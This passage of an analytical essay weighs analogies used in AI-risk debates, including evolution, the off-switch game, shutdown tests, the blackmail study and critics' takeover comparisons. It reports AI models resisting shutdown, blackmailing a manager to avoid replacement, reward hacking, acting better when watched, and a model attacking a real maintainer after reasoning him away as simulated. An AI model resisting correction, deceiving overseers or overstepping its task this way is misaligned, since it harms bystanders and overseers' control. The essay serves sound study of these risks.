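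It would be hard to pick a winner from these comparisons without already knowing how AI training works.

 

### A designer in place of evolution

Byrnes accepts most of these criticisms of the usual comparison but thinks a better story leads to a similar worry. In this story, a demigod called Ev designs humans in Africa 100,000 years ago and wants each of them to have high genetic fitness. She can't make fitness their conscious goal, because none of them would understand it. Instead, she gives them brains that learn and inborn drives, so that injuries hurt and sugar tastes good when they are hungry. She tests the design on small groups, adjusts it until they reproduce well, and leaves.

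Ev comes back in 2025. People now care about the position of Jupiter and the exact design of their tattoos. Some dislike the hunger she gave them and take Ozempic to suppress it. The curiosity that once led them to explore the landscape now keeps them indoors playing video games. She recognises all the drives she installed, but she would never have predicted what people do with them.

Ev stands for the programmers who will build advanced AI, the inborn drives for the rewards they choose, and human learning for AI training. Her long absence stands for a period in which AI systems act and invent things without people following the details. The story compares AI training to learning within a lifetime, as critics say it should, and it doesn't depend on natural selection being mindless. In the story, humans create the new situations themselves, by inventing things like ice cream and video games.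 A sufficiently inventive AI would likewise create options that its training never covered.

One objection is that Ev was careless and could have foreseen many of these surprises. Byrnes hopes that programmers will do better but points out that the surprises are much easier to predict in hindsight. Another objection is that programmers can test an AI before they release it and examine its internal workings. Byrnes supports both but doubts that they can give much confidence about an AI that keeps learning. He has seen a lot of human behaviour and knows his own mind from the inside, yet he has very little idea what humanity will be like in the distant future.

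Supervision is a more serious difficulty for the story. Ev ignored humanity for 100,000 years, and Byrnes agrees that the situation is different if programmers watch their AI closely. Optimists add that people can judge many things they couldn't do themselves. Byrnes, for example, doesn't know how to make a super-plague but is firmly against anyone making one. An AI that had learned such preferences could apply them to inventions nobody had thought of, and check with a person when unsure. Byrnes remains mostly pessimistic because he expects AI systems to keep changing their ideas and options until people can no longer keep up.

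The story depends heavily on Ev's absence. This makes it a reasonable model of an AI that learns and acts for years with little oversight, but a poor model of a chatbot whose developers can retrain it next month. Ev also has less control than a developer because she sets the drives but doesn't choose what each human learns from.

### Has evolution failed?

All these versions assume that humans turned out badly by evolution's standard, which is odd given that there are about eight billion humans and fewer than a million other great apes. Byrnes cites Jacob Cannell and Katja Grace as people who think Ev should be fairly pleased. Most people still want children, and our descendants may one day spread through the galaxy.

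*The Evolution Argument Sucks* adds that critics of humanity's evolutionary record often misunderstand what evolution selects for. An animal with extra copies of its DNA in every cell would have more copies of its genes but no more offspring, so natural selection wouldn't favour it. Selection favours traits that get passed on, and many people want to pass on their traits. The essay also suggests that a stronger urge to reproduce might have left fewer humans alive today, because people would have had less time to develop industry. A commenter replied that nobody could measure this, but we can count babies, and people have far fewer than they could.

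Soares responds by separating two claims. The modest one is that people don't literally try to maximise their genetic fitness. He asks whether you would agree to die now if something would then use your atoms to spread your genes as widely as possible. Anyone whose only aim was genetic fitness would gladly agree. Byrnes makes the same point by observing that men don't bid their life savings for the chance to be sperm donors. Soares's bolder claim is that if an AI valued goodness only in the way we value genetic fitness, the future wouldn't be very good.

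The modest claim seems clearly true, even though there are eight billion of us. The bolder one depends on what happens later. If people someday copy their minds onto computers and stop using DNA, has evolution succeeded or failed? Byrnes calls questions like this "very stupid", because Ev is fictional and readers can give her any wishes they like. But AI developers are real, and they would care a great deal whether an AI kept people alive or only preserved something that resembled them.

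The population figures are also an average over billions of people, some of whom have no children. That average is reassuring if many AI systems with different faults share power, but much less so if a single AI gains control, since nothing would compensate for its faults.

### From "can" to "will"

Most critics accept a weak conclusion from evolution, that a process which selects for one thing can produce a mind that wants something else. One case is enough to prove that this can happen, and Byrnes, for example, accepts evolution as such a case.

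The human case is a single example, so it can't establish the strong conclusion that this will happen to AI, just as one chimpanzee can't show what usually happens when people raise animals. Evolution also fails the coverage test here, because premise 3 simply asserts that evolution and AI training are alike in the ways that matter, which is what people disagree about.

One commenter on *The Evolution Argument Sucks* thinks the real argument doesn't depend on evolution, which is one example of a general point about training. Developers who train a very complicated system until it makes few errors on the training data don't learn how it avoids errors, so they can't be confident about how it will behave in very different conditions.

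This is a better argument than the comparison, and it applies directly to neural networks. But it supports only uncertainty about how an AI will behave, whereas the book claims that an AI is "vanishingly unlikely" to behave well. Justifying that claim would also require knowing that good outcomes are extremely rare among those the training allows.

Doomimir tries to supply that extra premise in *The Standard Analogy*. If people can survive only when 100 bits of an AI's goals are exactly right, and each bit is as likely to be wrong as right, the chance of success is 1 in 2¹⁰⁰, or about one in 10³⁰. Simplicia doubts that the target is so small. The calculation also treats the AI's goals as a series of coin tosses, although training is meant to make some results far more likely than others. Billions of examples contain far more than 100 bits of information, but they may not contain the right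 100, which is the same problem as with the helpful and the pleasing chatbot.

### What experiments on trained models have found

Researchers can now train a model to do one thing and measure what else it does. The best-known result comes from a 2025 experiment by Jan Betley and colleagues, which *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) summarises and builds on. They took language models that already behaved well and trained them further on answers containing code with security flaws. The models learned to write insecure code, but they also began to give toxic and harmful replies to ordinary questions unrelated to programming. This effect, which researchers call emergent misalignment, was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct.

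This is direct evidence for the weak conclusion, since nobody had trained the models to be generally harmful. It is weaker evidence for the strong one, because these researchers rewarded bad behaviour and got more of it than they had asked for. In Soares's story, the developers reward good behaviour and get bad behaviour later.

In the comparison groups, training on secure code didn't have this effect, and neither did training on the same kind of insecure code when the data presented it as educational. The models seem to have learned something about what sort of assistant would give such an answer, in addition to the code itself. Comparing training to evolution or childhood wouldn't have led anyone to expect this. *Selective breeding as an alternate analogy* notes that people's personalities don't usually change so wildly because of a few recent rewards.

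Newer experiments have examined how far the harm spreads. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) measured how similar test prompts were to the harmful training data, using the numbers a model computed as it read a prompt before that training. After the training, GPT-5.4 rated how evil each answer was on a scale from 0 to 100. In all twelve settings, the ratings correlated strongly with similarity, so the models tended to behave worse on prompts that were closer to their training data.

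Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment*, also found that the harm was broad but uneven. A model's internal activity on the test questions before the narrow training could predict how well aligned its answers would be afterwards. They also varied the training schedule, but found no strong examples of a model that learned the narrow task equally well and stayed better behaved elsewhere.

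These results count against the book's claim that an AI's preferences are practically impossible to predict, at least for small changes to existing models. They don't show that the preferences will be good, and the failed search for a better schedule suggests that knowing about a side effect may not be enough to avoid it. In both sets of experiments, the researchers supplied the harmful examples, so they were predicting where a known fault would spread, which is easier than discovering an unknown one.

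Reward hacking is closer to what Soares fears, because the developers want something good. In reward hacking, a system scores well without doing what the score is supposed to measure, for example by making a program pass its tests without fixing it. Also in 2025, researchers at Anthropic reported that a model that learned to cheat in this way, in training similar to that of commercial models, became misaligned in other ways too. They had first told the model about ways to cheat, through specially written documents or instructions, and then trained it on programming tasks where cheating would work. So the experiment doesn't show that a fault in the scoring would have been enough by itself to produce this result.

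The result supports the practical worry in premise 4, that developers may not get what they intend. But it doesn't closely match the evolution story, which people usually tell as an example of inner misalignment. Here the score was wrong, which makes it at least partly outer misalignment. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey of the subject, lists goal misgeneralization, in which a system learns the wrong goal from its training, among the synonyms and close relatives of reward hacking. The distinction matters here because the two problems call for different remedies. The flattering chatbots are ambiguous in the same way, since their developers did reward them for pleasing people.

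The book's supplementary material gives further examples of "alien drives", including Claude Opus 4 resorting to blackmail and Grok calling itself "MechaHitler". Barnett and colleagues reply that all of this is recognisably human, and that Hitler was a real person. They are right that the examples fit badly with a theory of incomprehensible motives. But a very powerful AI with human motives could still be dangerous, so their objection applies more to the word "alien" than to the worry about AI.

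None of these experiments tests the sharp left turn, because that would require a large jump in ability. Pope listed eight methods for making AI behave as intended and eleven recent advances in AI capabilities, and didn't expect any of the 88 combinations to fail catastrophically. Mowshowitz accepts that it is some evidence that such methods continue to work, since failure would have been bad news. But he notes that they have worked on systems of broadly similar ability, and the argument was always that they would fail on much more capable ones.

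Soares wrote in 2022 that he wouldn't be reassured by a model that answered moral questions as well as other questions. He said he might change his mind if AI passed certain levels of ability without a sharp left turn, but he didn't specify the levels and only hoped to recognise them when they arrived. This helps explain why critics call the theory unfalsifiable.

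## The robot that will not be switched off

In Soares's story, an AI starts trying to avoid shutdown after its abilities suddenly grow. Stuart Russell's coffee robot has a reason to resist shutdown even without such growth because, as Russell puts it, you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead.

The story answers people who thought a machine would resist only if somebody had programmed it to protect itself. Its target argument is roughly this:

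1. A robot does whatever gives it the best chance of achieving its goal.
2. It can't achieve the goal once somebody has switched it off.
3. It is able to stop people from switching it off.
4. Therefore it will stop them, although nobody gave it a wish to survive.

The story explains this simple case of instrumental convergence well, but the argument is less secure as a prediction of what real machines will do. On Gallow's analysis, a useful means may still not be worth the trouble. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, adds that a robot may have several goals, one of which could be to respect what people want. People also use the argument to explain why nobody could switch off an AI that was about to cause a catastrophe. That explanation requires the AI to prefer staying on even when carrying on would lead to catastrophe, yet a catastrophe would ruin many goals, including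 bringing people coffee.

The story also implicitly assumes that the robot is certain of its goal. When its owner reaches for the switch, the robot treats this only as an obstacle. A human assistant would wonder what was wrong. The café might be on fire, or the owner might have just remembered a doctor's advice about caffeine.

### Why an uncertain robot might wait

Russell and three colleagues examined this assumption with a simple mathematical model in *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016). In the model, a robot tries to do whatever is best for a human but doesn't know exactly what that is. It is considering an action and has three options. It can act at once, bypassing the human. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can announce its plan and wait for the human to either allow the action or switch it off.

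Suppose the robot thinks there is a 60% chance that the action is worth +10 to the human and a 40% chance that it is worth −10. The human knows which. The expected values are:

| Robot's choice | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once | 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−10) | 2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |
| Wait for the human | 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 | 6 |

Waiting has an expected value 4 higher than acting, because the human prevents a loss of 10 in the 40% of cases where the action would be harmful. The robot leaves its off switch alone because the human's decision is evidence of whether the action would be harmful.

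Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved a general version of this result. If the human always decides correctly, the robot never does worse by waiting, and it does strictly better if it thinks the action could be either good or bad. But the benefit of waiting shrinks as the robot becomes more confident. If it is 99% sure that the action is worth +10 rather than -10, the expected value is 9.8 for acting and 9.9 for waiting.

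Now suppose the robot is certain that the action is worth 2, the same value the uncertain robot expected from acting. Waiting for a perfect human is also worth 2, so the robot loses nothing by waiting. But if the human wrongly switches the robot off one time in ten, waiting is worth only 0.9 × 2 = 1.8. Like the coffee robot, this robot expects to learn nothing from the human, so the switch can lower the value it expects but never raise it.

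The uncertain robot can tolerate the same fallible human. If the human makes the wrong decision one time in ten, whether the action is good or bad, waiting is worth

0.6 × 0.9 × 10 + 0.4 × 0.1 × (−10) = 5,

which is still much better than 2. In this example the human would have to be wrong more than 40% of the time before the robot did better by acting alone.

So the game applies the substitution test to the coffee story. It changes one detail, the robot's certainty, and the verdict reverses. The target argument therefore needs that certainty as a premise, and anyone who uses the story to predict how real machines will behave has to defend it.

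A robot that always waits isn't ideal either. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, where it would be irresponsible to offer the toddler an off switch. The car is right to trust its own judgment here, but the example is uncomfortable because a sufficiently confident machine might treat adults the same way.

Developers can't solve this by making a robot extremely unsure of everything, because it would have to ask about every action or choose badly. In the researchers' simulations, the uncertainty did more harm when the robot had more actions to choose from. They conclude that an overconfident robot is difficult to correct and an underconfident one is ineffective.

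### What the robot has to believe

The result depends on strong assumptions about how the robot thinks. The philosopher Neth argues in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (2025) that a robot might not value learning what people want, and might misunderstand them even if it did.

The claim that a robot should value learning rests on a theorem from 1967. It shows that free information never makes an agent worse off on average if the agent maximises expected value and is sure it will update its beliefs correctly. But some reasonable agents don't maximise expected value. A cautious agent, which people might well want to build, may give extra weight to the worst outcome. Because evidence can mislead, such an agent may sometimes prefer not to look at it. Exact updating also takes so much computation that any real machine would have to approximate it, and a sensible machine would allow for the chance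 of a mistake. Neth points out that even a small chance of such a mistake means the machine should refuse free information in some situations.

This shows that the game doesn't guarantee obedience, but it doesn't show that a robot would often refuse information. Misunderstanding is the more practical worry. Neth adapts an example of Russell's in which Rob, an AI assistant, is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anything from −10 to 90, so booking without asking is worth 40 on average. If Rob asks first, there is a 90% chance that Alice says yes. The booking is worth 45 on average in those cases, so asking is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5.

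That advantage is small enough for a bad phone line to remove it. If Rob mistakes yes for no, or no for yes, 2% of the time, asking is worth

0.98 × 40.5 + 0.02 × 0.1 × (−5) = 39.68,

and Rob does better by booking the hotel without asking. The break-even point is an error rate of about 1.2%. A less confident Rob could put up with far more noise. So the machines most likely to bypass people are the confident ones, and machines may become more confident as they become more capable.

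*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) also drops the assumption that the robot can always trust the human to choose rationally. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' game, the human's decision is the robot's only way to learn what the human wants. They acknowledge that a robot with another source of information might disable the switch, learn from that source instead, and then decide for itself.

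A robot could accept shutdown for reasons other than uncertainty. Thorstad describes asking a dog to drop something disgusting it picked up on a walk. The dog would rather eat it but obeys. A robot could likewise want to fetch coffee unless somebody asks it to stop. This wouldn't completely solve the problem, because a robot that obeyed every order to stop might still prefer not to hear one.

By contrast, Thornley, the philosopher who invented the story about God's coin, proves that under six assumptions, an agent that expects a better result if it stays on will reliably try to prevent shutdown. One assumption is that the agent cares only about results and has no objection to tampering with its switch as such, but developers might be able to build a machine that does object. The mathematics shows which properties matter, but Neth notes that nothing in the design of current language models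 obviously corresponds to a rule such as maximising expected value. Finding out whether real models resist shutdown requires testing them.

### A shutdown in the middle of a maths test

In 2025 Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behaviour, ran a test very like the coffee story. They asked thirteen models to solve a series of maths problems. Partway through, each model learned that asking for the next problem would shut it down. They counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer further problems.

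Thorstad's summary of the results shows how much depended on the instructions:

| Instruction about shutdown | How often models resisted |
|---|---|
| No instruction to allow it | 88% to 95% for o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4 |
| Allow it | 0% for GPT-5, 2% for o3, 72% for Grok 4 |
| Allow it even if it interferes with the task | 67% for Grok 4 |
| It takes priority over "literally any other instruction" | 2% for Grok 4 |

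The highest rates are the least surprising, because the models had orders to finish a task and nobody had told them that shutdown mattered more. Grok 4's result is more worrying, because it still resisted shutdown in two-thirds of runs after an instruction that most people would consider clear.

Researchers at Google DeepMind suspected that the models were confused about which instruction took priority. They ran a similar test on Gemini 2.5 Pro, with 1,000 runs of each version, and counted anything except immediate compliance as a failure. The model complied at once in 7% of runs when it had no instruction about shutdown, and in 84% when the researchers told it to allow shutdown. When they told it that shutdown took precedence over everything else and explained how to comply, the figure rose to 100%. It stayed at 100% when they added that they would wipe the model and replace it with a newer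 one. The clarified instructions also eliminated resistance in o3 and o4-mini.

The DeepMind team then removed the conflict by asking for the shutdown only after the models had finished the maths. All three complied every time. The researchers concluded that ambiguous instructions explained the earlier behaviour better than a drive to survive did, though they didn't rule out a mild preference for survival.

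A member of Palisade replied that the group had never claimed the models wanted to survive. Palisade also thought the models were mostly trying to complete their task. The remaining disagreement was about how well clear instructions work, since even Palisade's strongest wording hadn't stopped every model from resisting shutdown.

The coffee story does rather well on the mechanism test. Russell's robot resists shutdown only because it hasn't delivered the coffee, and would have no reason to resist once it had. The DeepMind team found the same pattern when it moved the shutdown to the end of the task. People sometimes describe the DeepMind result as a refutation of the worry about shutdown, but it refutes only the film version, in which a machine resists because it wants to stay alive.

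The story is a less accurate guide to what happens next. Russell's robot keeps its goal whatever it is told, whereas these models mostly changed their behaviour when somebody explained what mattered more. This helps anyone who can anticipate the conflict and write the explanation. A developer can mention the off switch because it is famous, but would find it much harder to write instructions about every other restriction that might get in the way of a long task.

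Thorstad also notes that no model had to choose between shutdown and serious harm to anyone, that the study used a single kind of task, and that most of the resistance after a plain instruction to allow shutdown came from one of the thirteen models. The results show that some models resist shutdown in some situations, but they are weak evidence about what a future model would do in a catastrophe.

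### Blackmail at a fictional company

Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment*, also from 2025, added a person the AI could harm to avoid being shut down. Its best-known test gave an AI access to the email of a fictional company. The AI could work out from the messages that a manager was having an affair and planned to shut it down at five o'clock. The researchers wanted to see whether it would threaten to reveal the affair unless the manager cancelled the shutdown.

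They tested sixteen models from several companies. In one version, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash used blackmail in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. Anthropic's report, part of which Hou and colleagues reprint, attributes the behaviour to "deliberate strategic reasoning" rather than confusion. It adds that Anthropic knew of no such case outside a test.

In most versions the AI had a goal that conflicted with the company's plans, so it could have had the same motive as the coffee robot. But Anthropic also tried a version with no assigned goal, in which the emails promised that the replacement would have exactly the same priorities. Most models still resorted to blackmail. The reasons in their output included distrust of the promise, the conclusion that losing them must be bad for the company, and the claim that self-preservation was critical. This goes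 beyond Russell's story, because an unfinished task doesn't explain the blackmail. Anthropic couldn't tell how much of the behaviour came from self-preservation, bad reasoning or suspicion of the set-up.

The situation is suspiciously neat, because a few emails contain both a threat to the AI and the means to remove it. A model trained on many thrillers may recognise the plot and continue it. To check, Anthropic asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether it was in a test before it acted. It committed blackmail in 55.1% of the runs where it wrote that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those where it wrote that it was being tested.

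These figures are evidence against the idea that the model was just playing along with a story. If it had been, it should have been at least as willing to commit blackmail when it thought nobody would suffer. The figures suggest that it behaved better when it thought somebody was checking, in which case staged tests would make models look safer than they are. However, the researchers didn't control which runs the model treated as real. Whatever led it to call a situation real might also have made it more likely to choose blackmail, so the comparison can't show that the belief caused the difference.

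### Lessons from a chimpanzee called Nim

Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, thought that many such studies drew conclusions too quickly. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, they criticized research on "scheming" (covertly and strategically pursuing goals that people don't want) and compared it to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes human language.

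Those attempts seemed to go well at first. A chimpanzee named Washoe learned 132 signs, and she signed "water bird" when she first saw a swan. Herb Terrace, a psychologist who hoped to take his chimpanzee Nim to Africa as an interpreter, then recorded every exchange between Nim and the trainers. The recordings showed that the trainers were unconsciously prompting the signs they hoped to see. Nim's longest "sentence" was a string of sixteen signs begging for an orange, and it had no grammar. Nim had apparently learned that he got treats sooner if he signed a lot.

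Summerfield and colleagues think the field went wrong because exciting claims attracted attention, researchers badly wanted to be right, and striking anecdotes replaced controlled comparisons. Nobody had said clearly what would count as language, or what more ordinary explanation they needed to rule out. Summerfield and colleagues see similar weaknesses in research on scheming.

One example from Summerfield and colleagues is an experiment in which researchers told a model to pursue a goal such as better public transport "at all costs", adding that "nothing else matters". When the model then learned that its developers had a different goal, it sometimes took an unethical action to pursue the one it had been given. This shows that a model can scheme when somebody practically orders it to. It is much weaker evidence that the model tends to scheme without such instructions, and Summerfield and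 colleagues want researchers to distinguish what a model can do from what it tends to do. They also object to describing a model's behaviour in terms of what it wants or believes when a simpler description would do.

The comparison with apes is itself a scenario, with the usual limits. It is useful as a warning about methods, because people who hope for a dramatic result can fool themselves whether they study chimpanzees or software, but it can't show that the result is false this time. Summerfield and colleagues point out that AI, unlike apes, did master language. They also say that they aren't dismissing the danger and accept that scheming is possible in theory.

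The shutdown tests show that the criticism can be useful. The DeepMind team's version with the shutdown at the end was the kind of control condition that Summerfield and colleagues had asked for, and it ruled out an explanation that Palisade's first result had left open. In its reply to the DeepMind team, Palisade accepted the related point that almost any behaviour will appear if researchers try enough different instructions, so readers need to know how long they searched. Palisade said it had found the shutdown result on roughly its second attempt. It also said that examples alone, including its own, don't explain why a model behaves as it does.

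The blackmail study is harder to defend on these grounds because its scenario was built around a single tempting act. But the study tested many models, varied the conditions and reported a version without a goal, which is much more systematic than recording an anecdote such as "water bird".

### Replaying a real incident

Staged tests would be easier to interpret if researchers could compare them with something a model had done to real people. Such a case occurred in July 2026, when the institute was testing how well AI systems could attack a simulated computer network. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the simulation and tried to attack a software project whose maintainer had nothing to do with the test. The institute reported that no harm resulted (AISI, 2026).

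The institute had deliberately left internet access on. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model's usual safeguards against hacking were off, and it took unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs. During the main attack, it described the maintainer as a simulated character. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that the institute still didn't know in August how far the model had believed this.

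The institute's researchers replayed the incident in a simulation, where nothing the model did could affect the outside world (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*). They took the summary of its work that the model wrote just before the attack and added evidence that the maintainer was a real person. They then either let the model continue or asked it what it thought.

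After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the task. When the researchers let it continue, it attacked anyway in every run they observed, even with sixteen additions. When they then added an explicit order not to attack, it still attacked in three of 25 runs.

So evidence that its action would hurt someone made no visible difference to what Mythos 5 did. It could state the relevant fact and carry on, but a direct order stopped it most of the time. Models in the shutdown tests also responded best to an explicit statement of what took priority. The result is a bad sign for anyone who hopes that models will behave like the uncertain robot in the off-switch game, which changes its plan when it learns that the plan would make the human worse off.

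The institute attributes this to something like motivated reasoning. When the researchers asked whether the maintainer was real, the model often gave poor arguments that he or she was simulated. For instance, it treated signs that the maintainer used AI tools as signs that the maintainer was an AI. The researchers listed fifteen kinds of clearly invalid argument, and every one they observed supported the conclusion that let the model continue. They think the most likely motive was completing the task, although they admit this is hard to establish. If they are right, Mythos 5 had the same motive as the coffee robot, but the obstacle was a maintainer rather than an off switch.

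"Motivated reasoning" is the sort of human description that Summerfield and colleagues warned about. But Järviniemi and colleagues tie it to something they could count, and they compared Mythos 5 with other models. Six of the seven models in the replays often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. But when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three models showed a clear gap between their answers and their actions.

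A further test used 100 new scenarios to check whether the original incident was a fluke. Mythos 5 attempted the final stage of an attack on an outsider in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, and six other models in 8% or fewer. Mythos 5.1, a later version, did so in 0.3%.

This apparently rapid progress is hard to interpret because newer Anthropic models were also much more likely to suspect that they were being tested. Mythos 5 raised this possibility in only 2% of runs, and Järviniemi and colleagues can't tell whether its successors are better behaved or better at noticing tests. GPT-6 Astra presents a different problem. In 89% of runs, it concluded that its tool results were fabricated, and it might act differently if it thought they were genuine.

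A model may therefore behave better than usual if it suspects that researchers are judging its conduct, as Claude Opus 4 seemed to in the blackmail test, but worse if it decides that the people it is about to harm are imaginary. In the real incident, Mythos 5 wrongly decided that the person was imaginary.

For this reason the institute advises researchers to treat bad behaviour in a staged test as important evidence even when the model says everything is simulated. The advice is easiest to justify for Mythos 5, because it did much the same thing outside the simulation. Anthropic's 2025 report describes no blackmail outside a test. The replays can't provide such a case, because the model in them was trying to finish a hacking task and was in no danger of shutdown.

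## Comparisons used by critics of AI risk arguments

People who think the dangers of AI are exaggerated argue from comparisons too, and these need the same five tests.

### Cats and emus

In October 2016 the web developer Maciej Cegłowski gave a talk in Zagreb against the argument of Bostrom's book, and later put the text online as Idle Words' *Superintelligence* (2016). Among other things, he disputed the idea that a superintelligent AI would get its way because it was much cleverer than us. He asked how Stephen Hawking would get an unwilling cat into a carrier. Hawking could study cats for the rest of his life and still not persuade this one to get in. Cegłowski chose Hawking, who couldn't pick the cat up, because an AI on a server would have no body to lift it with. Einstein could have picked it up, but he would have been relying on strength rather than intelligence, and might still have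 failed. Groups of people can fail against animals too. In the 1930s Australia sent soldiers with machine guns to kill emus, and the birds scattered and survived.

The target argument is roughly this:

1. To take over, an AI would have to persuade people or overpower them.
2. Greater intelligence doesn't guarantee success at either.
3. Therefore a superintelligent AI might fail to take over.

Cegłowski claimed only that an AI "might struggle", and the example of one stubborn cat is enough to support that. Showing that an AI would probably fail would take much more evidence.

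Hawking and Einstein struggle with their pets for reasons that don't apply well to AI. Hawking can't persuade the cat because it doesn't understand language, but people do, and AI has already changed their political opinions more effectively than champion debaters could. Hawking could also have asked someone else to pick up the cat, just as an AI without a body could pay or persuade people to act for it. Einstein struggles mainly because he doesn't want to hurt his pet, but the AI in Bostrom's argument wouldn't be reluctant to cause harm.

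The emu comparison supports the opposite conclusion if it is made with island emus. The mainland birds outlasted the army, but European hunters without machine guns wiped out the smaller emus of King Island and Kangaroo Island within a few decades of arriving.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, answered the talk at length in *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* (2017). The best reply to the animal stories is in MIRI's *Davis on AI capability and motivation*, which answers a different critic. Humans have a decisive advantage over chimpanzees even though human power has important limits. An AI with a similar advantage over us could lose many small contests and still win the one that mattered. Yudkowsky used the same comparison in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). Chollet, an AI researcher, had complained that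 people treat intelligence as a superpower that gives almost supernatural control over the environment. Yudkowsky answered that this described humans well from a chimpanzee's point of view.

Chimpanzees are a selective example too. MIRI attributes humans' dominance over chimpanzees to accumulated knowledge as well as intelligence, and one person alone in a forest with no tools would not dominate many chimpanzees. The comparison shows that a decisive advantage is possible, but whether an AI would gain one depends on what it could learn, build and copy.

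### A colleague with cookies

Several newer comparisons come from the November 2025 essay by Barnett and two colleagues. All three founded Mechanize, a company that works to automate labour with AI, so they have a financial interest in the argument. That is a good reason to check their claims carefully, but it doesn't make the claims false.

In the online supplement to their book, in *Aren’t developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?*, Yudkowsky and Soares write that a chatbot's friendliness is weak evidence about its motives, because many different goals could lead an AI to act nicely. Barnett and colleagues reply that we could say this about anyone. A coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office might be generous or might be planning to poison everybody. People eat the cookies because nothing suggests a plot. The target argument is:

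1. AI systems behave well with most people most of the time.
2. Good behaviour can hide bad motives in anyone.
3. We shouldn't believe in a murderous plot without specific evidence of one.
4. There is no such evidence about AI.
5. Therefore it is implausible that friendly AI systems are secretly planning to kill us.

The story supports premise 3 well, and it is a fair answer to anyone who thinks AI must be plotting because it could be. But we trust the coworker partly because millions of coworkers have shared food and hardly any have poisoned it, and because this one has ordinary human feelings and fears prison. We have no comparable record for AI systems much more capable than people. Comparing AI to an ordinary coworker assumes that AI motives are fairly ordinary too, which is the disputed premise.

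The coworker comparison also allows only two motives, generosity and murder. Suppose the office pays this coworker a bonus for every compliment. The cookies are probably still safe, but they are now poor evidence of kindness, and the recipe may start to change in whatever way earns the most compliments. This version is closer to the view of Yudkowsky and Soares, who think AI systems have strange drives that mostly coincide with helpfulness. They point out that a model told to play a grizzled sea captain doesn't turn into one. *Won’t AIs care at least a little about humans?* adds that an AI that acts nicely 95% of the time isn't necessarily 95% nice, because its motives may produce nice behaviour now and different behaviour once it has more power.

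The bonus version is biased in the opposite direction, though, because a bonus leaves a coworker's character much as it was, while training can change what a model is like inside. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* questions the claim that AI motives will be alien, because models learn concepts such as honesty and helpfulness from human writing. Similarly, a coworker who grew up on stories about kindness might be kind even without a bonus.

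Premise 4 is true of a plot to kill everyone but not of lesser harm. Yudkowsky and Soares cite chatbots that encouraged users' delusions, though the same chatbots would agree, when asked in general terms, that doing so is harmful. Since the essay appeared, Mythos 5 has attacked a real software project during a test. Both cases are specific evidence that friendly behaviour in ordinary conversation doesn't guarantee good behaviour elsewhere, though neither involves a secret plan against humanity.

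### Enhanced humans, Microsoft and dragons

If some AI systems have bad motives, developers might still find and correct them in time. Yudkowsky and Soares think this will eventually stop working. They say that every solution has to be in place before any AI is capable of killing everyone, and has to work on the first try once one is.

Barnett and colleagues doubt that there will be such a sharp change. They imagine scientists genetically engineering people to be more intelligent. After many generations, the enhanced people could easily defeat everyone else. But it would be wrong to say that we had only one try at making this safe, because we would see problems in the earlier generations and adjust. Microsoft is their example of an agent of middling power. Nobody could easily switch it off or control it like a simple tool, yet it can't take over the world. They expect AI systems to spend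 time in the same position. Both comparisons support one argument:

1. AI systems will spend a long time strong enough to cause trouble but too weak to take over.
2. Faults that would be disastrous later will show themselves during that time.
3. Developers will fix them.
4. The fixes will keep working as the systems become more powerful.
5. Therefore people can make powerful AI safe through repeated correction.

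The engineered people satisfy premise 1 because the story spans many generations. A human generation lasts about 25 years, whereas OpenAI went from GPT-1 to GPT-5 in seven. If scientists could produce unbeatable people in a single generation, the story would be much less comforting. Readers may also expect the other premises to hold because the enhanced people are still people, with parents and human emotions. However, the comparison understates Barnett and colleagues' case in one respect, because developers can retrain an AI or test a thousand copies of it, and nobody can do that to a person.

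The Microsoft example shows only that a middle position exists, not how long an AI would stay there. Microsoft stays there for reasons that may not apply to AI. Its employees can resign, leak documents or testify in court, while a large group of identical AI systems might contain no dissenters. The East India Company gives a different impression. It began as a group of London merchants and came to rule much of India with its own army. The British government did eventually regain control, but it took over the company's territory only in 1858, after a rebellion.

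One reader of the essay on the Effective Altruism Forum made a similar substitution, replacing Microsoft with Elon Musk, whose $765 billion fortune was only about 0.5% of the value of all listed companies. The reader guessed that the chance of any single being dominating all others within ten years was below 0.001%. In the discussion under Barnett and colleagues' post, another reader replied that early humans were also more intelligent than other species but not more powerful than all of them combined, until one further jump in intelligence changed that. A superintelligent AI, unlike Musk, could also multiply as a species does.

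Yudkowsky and Soares have their own story about slow growth, in which you try to enslave unfriendly dragons. They write that how quickly the dragons grew up would hardly matter, because the adults would "all look at each other and nod and then roast you". Barnett and colleagues object that dragons don't exist, so we can't know whether raising them slowly would make them safer. That objection would also rule out the story about people engineered to defeat the rest of humanity, since such people don't exist either.

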